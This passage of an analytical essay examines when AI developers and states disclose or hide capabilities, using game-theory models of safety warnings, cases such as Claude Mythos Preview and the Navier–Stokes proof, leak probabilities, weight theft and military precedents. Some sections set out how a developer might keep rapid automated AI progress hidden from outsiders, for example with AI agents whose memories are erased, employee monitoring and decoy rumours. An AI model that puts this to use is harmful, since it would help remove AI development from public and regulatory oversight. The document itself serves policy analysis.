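Here *a* is the chance the companies first gave that the stage is possible, and *H* is the rate at which each company would succeed if it is. Suppose they start at 50% and *H* is one success per year. Without an announcement, their estimate falls to 27% after six months and 12% after a year. An announcement raises it to 100% at once.

A company that succeeds early announces it, because it can claim the full value of the first stage and its rival is not about to quit anyway. A company that succeeds later keeps quiet and hopes its rival will quit. A company that goes long enough without succeeding quits. In an earlier model by Choi (1991), one company's success always helps its rival by showing that the problem is solvable, but Choi assumed companies could not hide their successes.

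Leading AI developers are unlikely to quit the race altogether, but they do abandon research directions. If a developer knows that an approach works and a rival is about to drop it, the developer has a good reason not to reveal that it works.

Newer papers compare how an announcement encourages a rival with how it discourages one. Ding, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) examine milestones that show both that the goal is feasible and that the leader is further ahead, and find that companies disclose them when discouragement is the stronger effect. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, similarly find that an announcement deters a follower unless it makes the follower too optimistic about its own prospects. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment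 in Innovation Races*, conclude that very large rewards for winning make companies less willing to disclose breakthroughs along the way.

### Ding's model of safety warnings

Developers sometimes announce a capability to warn people about it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Ding models what happens when a competitor hears such a warning.

A laboratory that tests its AI may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It can then publish a warning, which helps defenders protect themselves, or say nothing. The laboratory also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up. The warning proves the danger without revealing whether the laboratory has reached the milestone. The rival then decides whether to accelerate its own research.

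Accelerating is worth *v*<sub>H</sub> to the rival if the laboratory is advanced and *v*<sub>L</sub> if it is not. It costs *c*, plus *h* for the extra risk of rushing ahead with something known to be dangerous. If *m* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced, the rival is indifferent when

*m* × *v*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *m*) × *v*<sub>L</sub> = *c* + *h*

In Ding's numerical example, *v*<sub>H</sub> is 10, *v*<sub>L</sub> is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3. The rival therefore accelerates after a warning if it thinks the chance is above 60%. Without any news it would put the chance at 22% and keep to its planned pace.

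The laboratory gains *b* from warning, because defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too and because it may receive some outside reward. It pays a cost *k* to verify and prepare the report, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates, the laboratory loses *K*, which is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, since an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect. When the rival accelerates after a fraction *x* of warnings, the share of laboratories with a dangerous finding that report it is

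(*b* − *K* × *x*) / 12

Ding sets *b* at 4 and assumes that 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. If the rival never accelerated, a third of laboratories of each kind would report. A warning would then have a 70% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, only 8% of advanced laboratories would report, compared with 25% of the others. The chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would fall to about 44%, and the rival would no longer benefit from accelerating.

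The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18% of the advanced ones report it and 28% of the others do. At these rates, a warning has a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which is the point at which the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not. The rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. A laboratory whose report would cost 3 publishes it if the laboratory is not advanced and stays silent if it is, even though the danger is the same.

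All of this can happen even when the rival fully accepts that the danger is real. That belief makes acceleration less attractive, but the rival also learns from the announcement that the laboratory is probably ahead. Meanwhile, the defenders miss most of the dangerous findings at the laboratories with the most advanced research.

If the gain from warning is smaller than even a less advanced laboratory's loss from acceleration, every laboratory might stay silent. Ding shows that this outcome depends on the rival assuming that any laboratory that broke the silence would be advanced, although less advanced laboratories would have more to gain from breaking it.

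### Why a larger reward can raise the risk

A government that pays for more public warnings could make an accident more likely if a rival responds by accelerating. In Ding's example, defenders who hear a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that accelerates raises it by 4. A warning therefore raises the risk on average if the rival accelerates more than 75% of the time.

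A larger reward leads more of the advanced laboratories to report. There would then be a greater chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, so the rival would accelerate more often. This deters just enough advanced laboratories from reporting to bring that chance back to 60%. The table shows the effect of different rewards, measured in the same units as the laboratory's other gains and losses.

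| Outside reward | Projects that produce a warning | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

A moderate reward makes an accident least likely. The reward helps because a laboratory deciding whether to warn considers its own losses from an accident but not anyone else's. If its own losses were large enough, the best reward would be zero.

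Without an outside reward, a laboratory in the model warns only when doing so lowers the overall risk. It pays for the report and loses ground if the rival speeds up, so it warns only if it expects the defenders to prevent more harm than the rival causes. With an outside reward, a warning is no longer guaranteed to lower the risk, because the laboratory may warn for the sake of the reward. Ding counts publicity as a reward. If the announcement of Mythos Preview attracted customers or investors, as Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" implies, Anthropic's willingness to make it is not evidence that the announcement reduced the risk.

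In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti use a different model, in which companies compete to be first to invest in a risky project. They also favor moderation, finding that promoting disclosure by everyone can backfire and that a moderate subsidy is best.

### A confidential channel

Laboratories could instead report dangers to defenders in private. Suppose a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points rather than 3. If the reward is 3.25 for either, a laboratory gains 4 from a public warning and 3.75 from a confidential report.

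An advanced laboratory now loses 0.25 by reporting privately, and it would lose 3 if the rival accelerated. It therefore prefers the confidential channel if the rival accelerates after more than 0.25 / 3, or about 8%, of public warnings. If the rival accelerated more often than that, no advanced laboratory would warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The share of public warnings after which the rival accelerates therefore falls from 61% to about 8%.

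Reporting also rises. About 31% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding now report it, roughly two-thirds of them publicly. Among other laboratories, 33% report publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. This improvement depends on the channel staying confidential and on confidential and public reports earning the same reward. A bonus for public reports would draw advanced laboratories back to public warnings and lead the rival to accelerate more often.

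### How much depends on the assumptions

Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so the 18%, 28% and 61% are not forecasts about real developers. The direction of the results depends on several assumptions:

- Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. If they said little about a laboratory's progress, a warning would only make the rival more cautious.
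- The rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, as in Kocourek's model when research is hard.
- Advanced laboratories lose more when the rival accelerates. Without this difference, they would report as often as the others.
- Acceleration adds more risk than a warning removes. Otherwise, even a large reward could not make warnings harmful on balance.

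Ding also assumes the warning contains no direct evidence of the laboratory's progress. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning about Mythos Preview, so OpenAI did not have to infer from the danger alone that Anthropic had a strong model. Real developers also have more than one rival. When Ding allows rivals to have different costs, larger rewards still produce more warnings and more acceleration, but rivals become somewhat more confident that the laboratories issuing warnings are advanced.

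In some races, rivals do less harm when they know more. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that an actor that overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. In that case, a truthful report of modest progress could slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on quick detection, and companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release it. But they must commit in advance, because a company that has already broken away secretly would not want to report it.

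### Do rivals respond in practice?

Some of the best evidence comes from drug development, where companies can often see which of their competitors' projects succeed. Zhang (2023), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors’ Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that drug companies invest less in research after a strong competitor discloses progress and more after a weak one does. This fits the theory that a rival gives up when it expects to lose and works harder when it thinks it can win.

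A 2021 study by Krieger, cited by Bobtcheff and colleagues, found that drug companies drop projects after seeing a competitor quit a similar one. Having less competition should encourage them, but they seem to conclude that the approach doesn't work. AI developers may also learn from each other's failures, though few announce when they abandon a line of research.

Examples from AI are rarer. The clearest is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a smooth flow can speed up without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize problems in 2000.

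OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It then started a new internal model on all the open ones and some easier problems. Nearly 100 AI agents worked for about 50 hours and found that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents solved it on September 5, about 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check.

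The rumor was partly wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. OpenAI believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes and contacted them to propose a joint announcement, then learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had been trying to match a result that its rivals did not have, and it reached that result first. A rumor can therefore encourage a competitor even when it exaggerates, and a developer can start a rumor without choosing to disclose anything.

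Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a similar explanation from Altman, who wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." But OpenAI cites both the rumors and a jump in its new model's performance as causes. It had been training the model since August 28 and might have tried it on famous problems within weeks even without the rumors.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI learned. Buckmaster alleged that the company had heard about his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method, Scientific American reports. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the proof. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models in their research. OpenAI says it did not look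 at their data but cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use helped improve its models.

Both teams drew heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine, so the similarity does not settle the dispute. If OpenAI knew only that somebody had succeeded, the case shows how learning that a problem is solvable can affect a rival. If it also knew the approach, copying played a part. In both accounts, OpenAI knew something about the other team's progress before its model found the proof.

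OpenAI's actions after the Mythos Preview announcement are weaker evidence. On April 14, 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its restricted program for cybersecurity users. Ding cautions that public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Giving defenders more access to a model is also different from speeding up research on the next one. To show that a warning sped up a competitor, researchers would need to compare the competitor's actions with its training and release schedules from before it heard the warning.

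## Can a leading developer keep a capability secret?

As with the Navier–Stokes rumor, a rival can learn that something has happened without learning exactly what. A developer with a strong internal model has four things to hide: that the model exists, how strong it is, how the developer built it, and its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Staff, customers, accidents and spies can expose any of these, but some are much harder to protect than others.

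### That a model exists

Everyone who works with a new model knows about it, and some of them tell outsiders. In March 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees in a memo that the company had finished the first stage of training a model code-named Spud, and that he expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks. The news site The Information soon obtained the memo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. On June 24 Altman told staff about the restricted release of GPT-5.6, and the press reported it within a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting* (2026).

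Some leaks may benefit the company, since word of a very strong model helps when it is raising money. A chief executive who writes to thousands of employees can expect the message to reach journalists. A few of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting to make secrecy harder.

Customers often know early too. Fortune (2025) reported that selected companies, including the legal AI startup Harvey, tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release in December 2025. The Information had already published the model's code name, Garlic, when Altman posted a video of himself cooking with garlic the day before the launch.

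Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model's existence stayed out of the news for 30 days, until *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that two security researchers had separately found a draft announcement of it. The draft was among close to 3,000 unpublished files that a misconfigured publishing system had left open to anyone who searched for them. After the discovery, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers.

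Outsiders can learn little about a particular model from data centers and spending. Satellites can photograph a data center, but a building that serves customers looks much like one that runs research. Business decisions can reveal more. Altman's memo on Spud came with news that OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for the new model.

### How strong it is

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and said it had no plans to release it. Staff used Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description in *Anthropic Risk Report*: Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.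 The public therefore knew that Model 2 existed and roughly how much more capable it was than Mythos 5, but could not try it.

For six weeks, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview while the company's best public model was Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares the two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and puts the difference at more than eight months of normal progress. The best public models from other companies scored within three points of Opus 4.6 in Epoch AI's data, so Anthropic's staff were probably well ahead of other companies' customers too.

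That estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic supplied the test results for Mythos Preview and may have tuned the model more closely to its own tests. The version that staff first used may have been weaker than the one Anthropic tested for publication. Mythos Preview also seems to belong to a new class of larger models, so the jump may not recur. Model 2's smaller improvement fits that explanation.

Outside testers can learn how strong a model is without the public finding out. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models. Each company could redact its private information from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities.

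A spy who stole a developer's test results might still misjudge the model. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risk from automated AI research and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

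Heavy use of a capability can also reveal its strength. In June 2026, 21 major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even if Anthropic and its partners had said nothing, security experts would have noticed the surge and might have suspected a new tool. A developer that used its model only for its own research would not produce such a visible sign.

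### How the developer built it

People who work on AI outside the companies may be only a few months behind insiders. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders estimate that a job at a frontier developer would tell Buck, a well-connected safety researcher, about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate is a guess about information that helps with safety, though company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. He often hears gossip about one developer from friends at another.

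OpenAI kept the method behind its first reasoning model, o1, secret unusually well. The method was to train a model by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. The project, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The press reported the name at the start of that period, but outsiders could only speculate about what Q* was. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew the method. In another case, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" paper on the subject.

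Rivals can copy a capability faster once its developer releases it. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead, and rivals then identify the key advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. DeepSeek's R1 matched an early version of o1 on several tests about four months after that version came out.

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model and accepted a job at OpenAI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets and that some talked about them at parties. He thought companies could guard their secrets much better, since probably only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms protect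 methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But many of those firms can temporarily stop departing staff from joining a competitor, which California's AI companies can't do.

Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when someone wants to share it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* examines the spies who gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. Two of them supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and having it from both reassured Soviet scientists that it was not a trick. A spy could pass on an AI training method in the same way, but not a good researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying. This may be one reason Meta was slow to catch up after hiring its rivals' researchers.

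Knowing only the broad outline of a method can save a rival a lot of time. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the atomic bomb project, the Smyth Report, which omitted many technical details. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. An AI developer that reveals its general approach but hides the details may help rivals more than it intends.

### The weights

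Customers and outside testers normally use a model through the developer's servers, so they never hold its weights. Weights have leaked after developers shared them. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

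A developer that keeps its model weights to itself mainly has to fear hackers and disloyal staff. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but a skilled thief would leave few signs. Discovery can also be slow. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Chinese national with stealing AI secrets from Google beginning in 2022. Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who believed that China could probably steal a developer's weights if it made this its top priority, even after an intensive private effort to improve security. Developers may have improved their defenses since then.

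Aschenbrenner also thought that GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the method behind them, because better models would soon replace GPT-4. He worried more about the theft of an AI system that could do AI research, since a thief could immediately use it to develop the next model.

Rivals can also imitate a model without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. They need access to the model to do this, so keeping it internal protects it from distillation as well as from public testing.

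### How long before others catch up?

A secret capability loses value when a competitor matches it, even if the secret never leaks. The table therefore shows how long developers kept models to themselves and how long others took to match released ones.

| What the delay measures | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-4: end of main training to release (Buck and Anders) | About 7 months |
| o1: project known to exist to release (Buck and Anders) | About 10 months |
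| Mythos Preview: internal use to published test results (Anthropic) | 42 days |
| GPT-4: time at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | About a year |
| o1: time at the top of the same index (Epoch AI) | A little over 3 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |

No model apart from GPT-4 has led the index for more than about three months. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months, but Buck and Anders think competition would now prevent the company from holding back a leading model that long.

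Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long a capability stays exclusive. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each target.

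Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which probably explains much of the difference. The private figure is therefore probably closer to the real gap, but some of the eight "private" benchmarks were not fully private, and the companies that hosted open-weight models for testing may have exaggerated the gap by running them badly. Few benchmarks had tested every important model, so the analysts had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge which comparisons were fair, and they overruled it in several cases. The method also measures only gaps that have already closed, so it can't predict how long today's leaders will stay ahead.

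Open-weight models lag the frontier by different amounts on different skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. But no open-weight model in these tests had matched the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By October GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

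These lags start when a closed model is released, so a developer that uses a model internally before releasing it has it to itself for longer than the lag. And some people who can download a model can't run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and that the company recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it.

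### Does automation make secrecy easier?

A developer that automates most of its research would have fewer employees who could reveal what it is doing. Some writers on AI risk think this could let a company keep even very rapid progress secret. A small team might direct thousands of AI agents. The company could read everything the agents wrote, erase their memories and keep them off the internet. It couldn't do these things to human researchers. It could also use AI to watch employees' computers for leaks and to give each person only the information they need for their task.

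A simple calculation shows how much numbers matter. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak in *m* months is

1 − 0.999^(*n* × *m*)

If 1,000 people know about the capability, the chance of a leak is 63% in the first month and 95% within three months. If 30 people know, it is 3% in the first month and 30% within a year.

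The people who remain may be more likely to talk, though. They would know more, and a researcher who believed the company was about to build something dangerous would have a stronger reason to warn the public. If the monthly chance for each of the 30 rose to 2%, the chance of a leak within the first month would be about 45%. Dismissing hundreds of researchers would also attract attention, unless the company moved them to other projects or had a plausible excuse.

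Money and computing power are further obstacles. Research on this scale could cost tens of billions of dollars, which a company might have to raise by selling weaker models. The company would also need a lot of computing power, but it could redirect existing data centers. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because they would have to know how much computing power the public products need and notice that the company had far more.

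Foreign intelligence services would also try to find out what the developer's AI can do. Replacing researchers with AI agents leaves fewer people to bribe, but a hacker who got into the system could find the whole project's records in one place. The company might also have to release its latest models because it needs customers' use of them to train better ones.

Buck and Anders expect the leading company to become more secretive if its AI speeds up its research and it pulls clearly ahead. It would then be under less pressure to release its best model, and gossip might stop. It seems plausible that the company could hide its method and the model's exact strength. It would have more trouble hiding that something important was happening, because investors, suppliers, officials and the remaining staff would all see parts of it.

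### Why people might ignore a true leak

A leak has little effect if nobody believes it. People have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so an employee who posts that the company's model has started to transform research sounds much like a promoter.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer has made a secret breakthrough. A rumor of a breakthrough appears 50% of the time if there has been one and 10% of the time if there hasn't. Someone who hears the rumor should then put the chance of a real breakthrough at about 9%. If false rumors are three times as common, that chance falls to about 3%. A company could therefore protect a real secret by spreading false rumors, although there is no evidence that any developer has done so.

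Readers sometimes distrust even official figures. One Anthropic system card reported employees' estimates of how much AI increased their output, and the median estimate among heavy users was that it doubled. A participant in an online discussion started by wunan basically didn't believe this, saying that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR experiment gave good reason for this doubt, since experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

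Documents are more convincing than an employee's word. Suppose authentic-looking internal records appear in 10% of cases where there is a breakthrough and 0.1% of cases where there isn't. Seeing them should raise the same 2% estimate to 67%. Work that outsiders can check, such as a new mathematical proof, would be even more convincing, but an employee who took it might be breaking the law. The Mythos leak was easy to believe because Anthropic confirmed it almost immediately. A developer that wanted to keep its secret could have refused to comment.

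### Weeks, months and years

| Secret | For weeks | For months | For years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Likely | Possible, but rumors are likely | Unlikely |
| How strong it is | Very likely | Likely if few outsiders can use it | Unlikely unless the developer is far ahead |
| How the developer built it | Very likely | Likely before release, less so afterwards | Details perhaps, but not the main idea |
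| The weights | Very likely | Likely | Uncertain against a determined state |

Even a few weeks of secrecy can matter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that secretly broke an agreement to go at half speed would gain a three-week lead if its rival took 42 days to notice. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for the same length of time before publishing results.

Whether a developer can keep a secret for months depends heavily on how many people are involved. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their findings about weaknesses in encryption quiet for months, but neither company had to give customers access to those findings. A model that hundreds of employees use every day is harder to hide, and a developer that needs revenue has a reason to sell it.

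Even a developer that guarded its weights perfectly could lose its advantage if others built models with the same capability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within about a year. Years of secrecy would be valuable mainly to a developer whose AI improved itself faster than rivals could follow, or to one with a method that nobody else found.

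## When do states reveal secret capabilities, and when do they hide them?

A government can often keep a capability secret for longer than a company can, because it has no customers to serve. But a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't announce it in time to deter an attack. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that the real Soviet Union kept Perimetr, a system for nuclear retaliation, secret for some time.

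The fictional machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but a clandestine capability might not, because an adversary who learns how it works may be able to block it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) describe a state's three options. If it hides the capability, it gets no deterrence from it. If it announces the capability without evidence, the adversary will probably not believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, the adversary may find a countermeasure, and the state then loses both the weapon and its deterrent effect.

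### When revealing costs little

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in long peacetime competitions have some reason to reveal secret capabilities, because they also want to impress their rivals and allies. Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to do so. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability more readily when they could replace it and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

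A simple inequality, which is not Green and Long's own, expresses both conditions. Let *G* be the political gain from revealing a capability and *W* its value in a war. Let *q* be the chance that the adversary counters it once it knows, and *r* the chance that the state can then replace it. Revealing is worthwhile when

*G* > *q* × (1 − *r*) × *W*

If the adversary has an 80% chance of countering the capability and the state has a 10% chance of replacing it, the state loses an average of 72% of the capability's wartime value by revealing it. If those chances are 30% and 60%, it loses 12%.

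Green and Long describe one case that strongly favored secrecy and one that strongly favored disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if they had learned of them, so the United States kept the program secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Publishing it risked little because other sources could provide similar intelligence and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

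These cases fit the theory well, but Green and Long chose them as illustrations. States hide some capabilities and exaggerate others, so historians see a biased sample. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites this bias as a reason to use mathematical models as well as case studies.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

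Soviet missile submarines of the 1960s were noisy, and their short-range missiles forced them to patrol fairly close to American shores. The United States became very good at tracking them but kept this ability secret. Revealing it might have made Soviet leaders more cautious by showing them that part of their nuclear force was in danger. But the Soviets could have responded by building quieter submarines, and the Americans had no ready substitute for the tracking ability they would have lost.

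A spy ring then told the Soviets about the American tracking ability anyway. Green and Long say that the leak confirmed American fears, and that the United States took years to recover some of that ability. The leak had roughly the effect that an official disclosure with proof would have had, so it is unusually good evidence that secrecy had been worthwhile.

The Soviet Union was slow to respond with quieter submarines. Cote's history of antisubmarine warfare dates its truly quiet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. By then, longer-range missiles had let Soviet submarines stay in "bastions", areas near home that ships and aircraft could protect. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, attributes the move to bastions to improving Western antisubmarine methods and a longstanding Soviet preference for defense. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article gives similar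 weight to Western antisubmarine success, alongside changes in the American nuclear threat.

By 1986, US officials had often said in public that the Soviets expected Western forces to attack their missile submarines in a war. Such statements could reinforce Moscow's fears without revealing how American forces found the submarines. They may also have helped protect Western shipping, because Soviet warships guarding the submarines were not free to attack it.

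### The risk of copying

Green and Long's conditions concern whether an adversary can block a capability. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes a reply from Green and Long, discusses the risk that the technology spreads. An adversary that can't block a weapon may still be able to build one, and so may countries that weren't the intended audience.

For AI, copying may be the larger danger, since rivals usually match a leading model within months. The inequality above doesn't account for copying, so a state could be better off hiding a capability even if it is easy to replace and hard to block.

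### Stealth aircraft

A state can also reveal part of a secret. Holmes suggests that governments show what a weapon can do and hide the technical details. American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, are the best-documented example. Mahnken, who runs a defense research institute in Washington, describes how the United States disclosed them in stages:

- In June 1975 a trade magazine reported that the Pentagon was funding research on an aircraft that could escape enemy radar.
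- From 1977 two secret test aircraft flew against radars, including real Soviet equipment, and proved almost undetectable.
- In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology but not that the Air Force was acquiring a stealth fighter.
- In October 1983 the Air Force declared the F-117 fighter operational, then hid it for five more years.
- In November 1988 the Pentagon unveiled the F-117 and, 12 days later, put the B-2 bomber on display.

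The Americans had good information about how fast the Soviets could respond to stealth aircraft. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least a decade. Green and Long add that the United States fed the Soviets false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

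The disclosures may also have led the Soviets to spend more on air defense. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defense budget by 8% a year. Mahnken considers such spending a benefit of revealing a weapon, since it leaves less money for offensive forces. But the increase began while the F-117 was officially secret, so the 1988 unveiling can't have caused all of it.

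Domestic politics helped determine the timing of disclosure. Brown spoke during a presidential campaign, partly to answer criticism that President Carter had canceled the B-1 bomber. The program would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the announcement, so it waited until after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Green and Long's theory can explain why the United States could disclose the program without losing too much, but not why it did so when it did.

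Secrecy also added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2, yet in 1981 the FBI found an engineer who had sold the Soviets information about its radar. Soldiers also get less practice with secret weapons. In the 1860s, the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that soldiers had little chance to work out how to use it, and it made little difference in the war with Prussia. A government that hides an advanced AI system from most of its own officers would face the same problem. Green and Long quote a US wargamer who called secret programs "magic pixie dust" because participants have to trust that they exist and will work.

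### Bluffs and crises

States also advertise capabilities they don't have. In 1955 the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 bombers past spectators in a way that made the fleet look much larger. The United States rigged tests of a missile interceptor in 1983 and 1984. It planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three attempts missed by too much. For the fourth, the organizers removed the explosive and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find. The interceptor hit the target, and officials announced a success.

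The Pentagon then abandoned the deception, partly because if the Soviets had discovered it, they would have doubted American technology in general, and that damage would have outweighed the benefit. An adversary that knows this history also has reason to doubt an honest demonstration.

Researchers disagree about whether a crisis is a good time to reveal a secret. Jensen and colleagues say states might reveal one then to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a dangerous standoff, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Mahnken expects revelation to work better in peacetime, because news of a weapon is unlikely to override the political pressures driving a crisis. But a weak state may have no better option, since it has less reason to save a secret for later if it is about to lose anyway.

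### Deterrence by doubt

Some states leave others unsure what weapons they have. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel has long been ambiguous about its nuclear weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains how ambiguity can suit both unarmed and armed countries.

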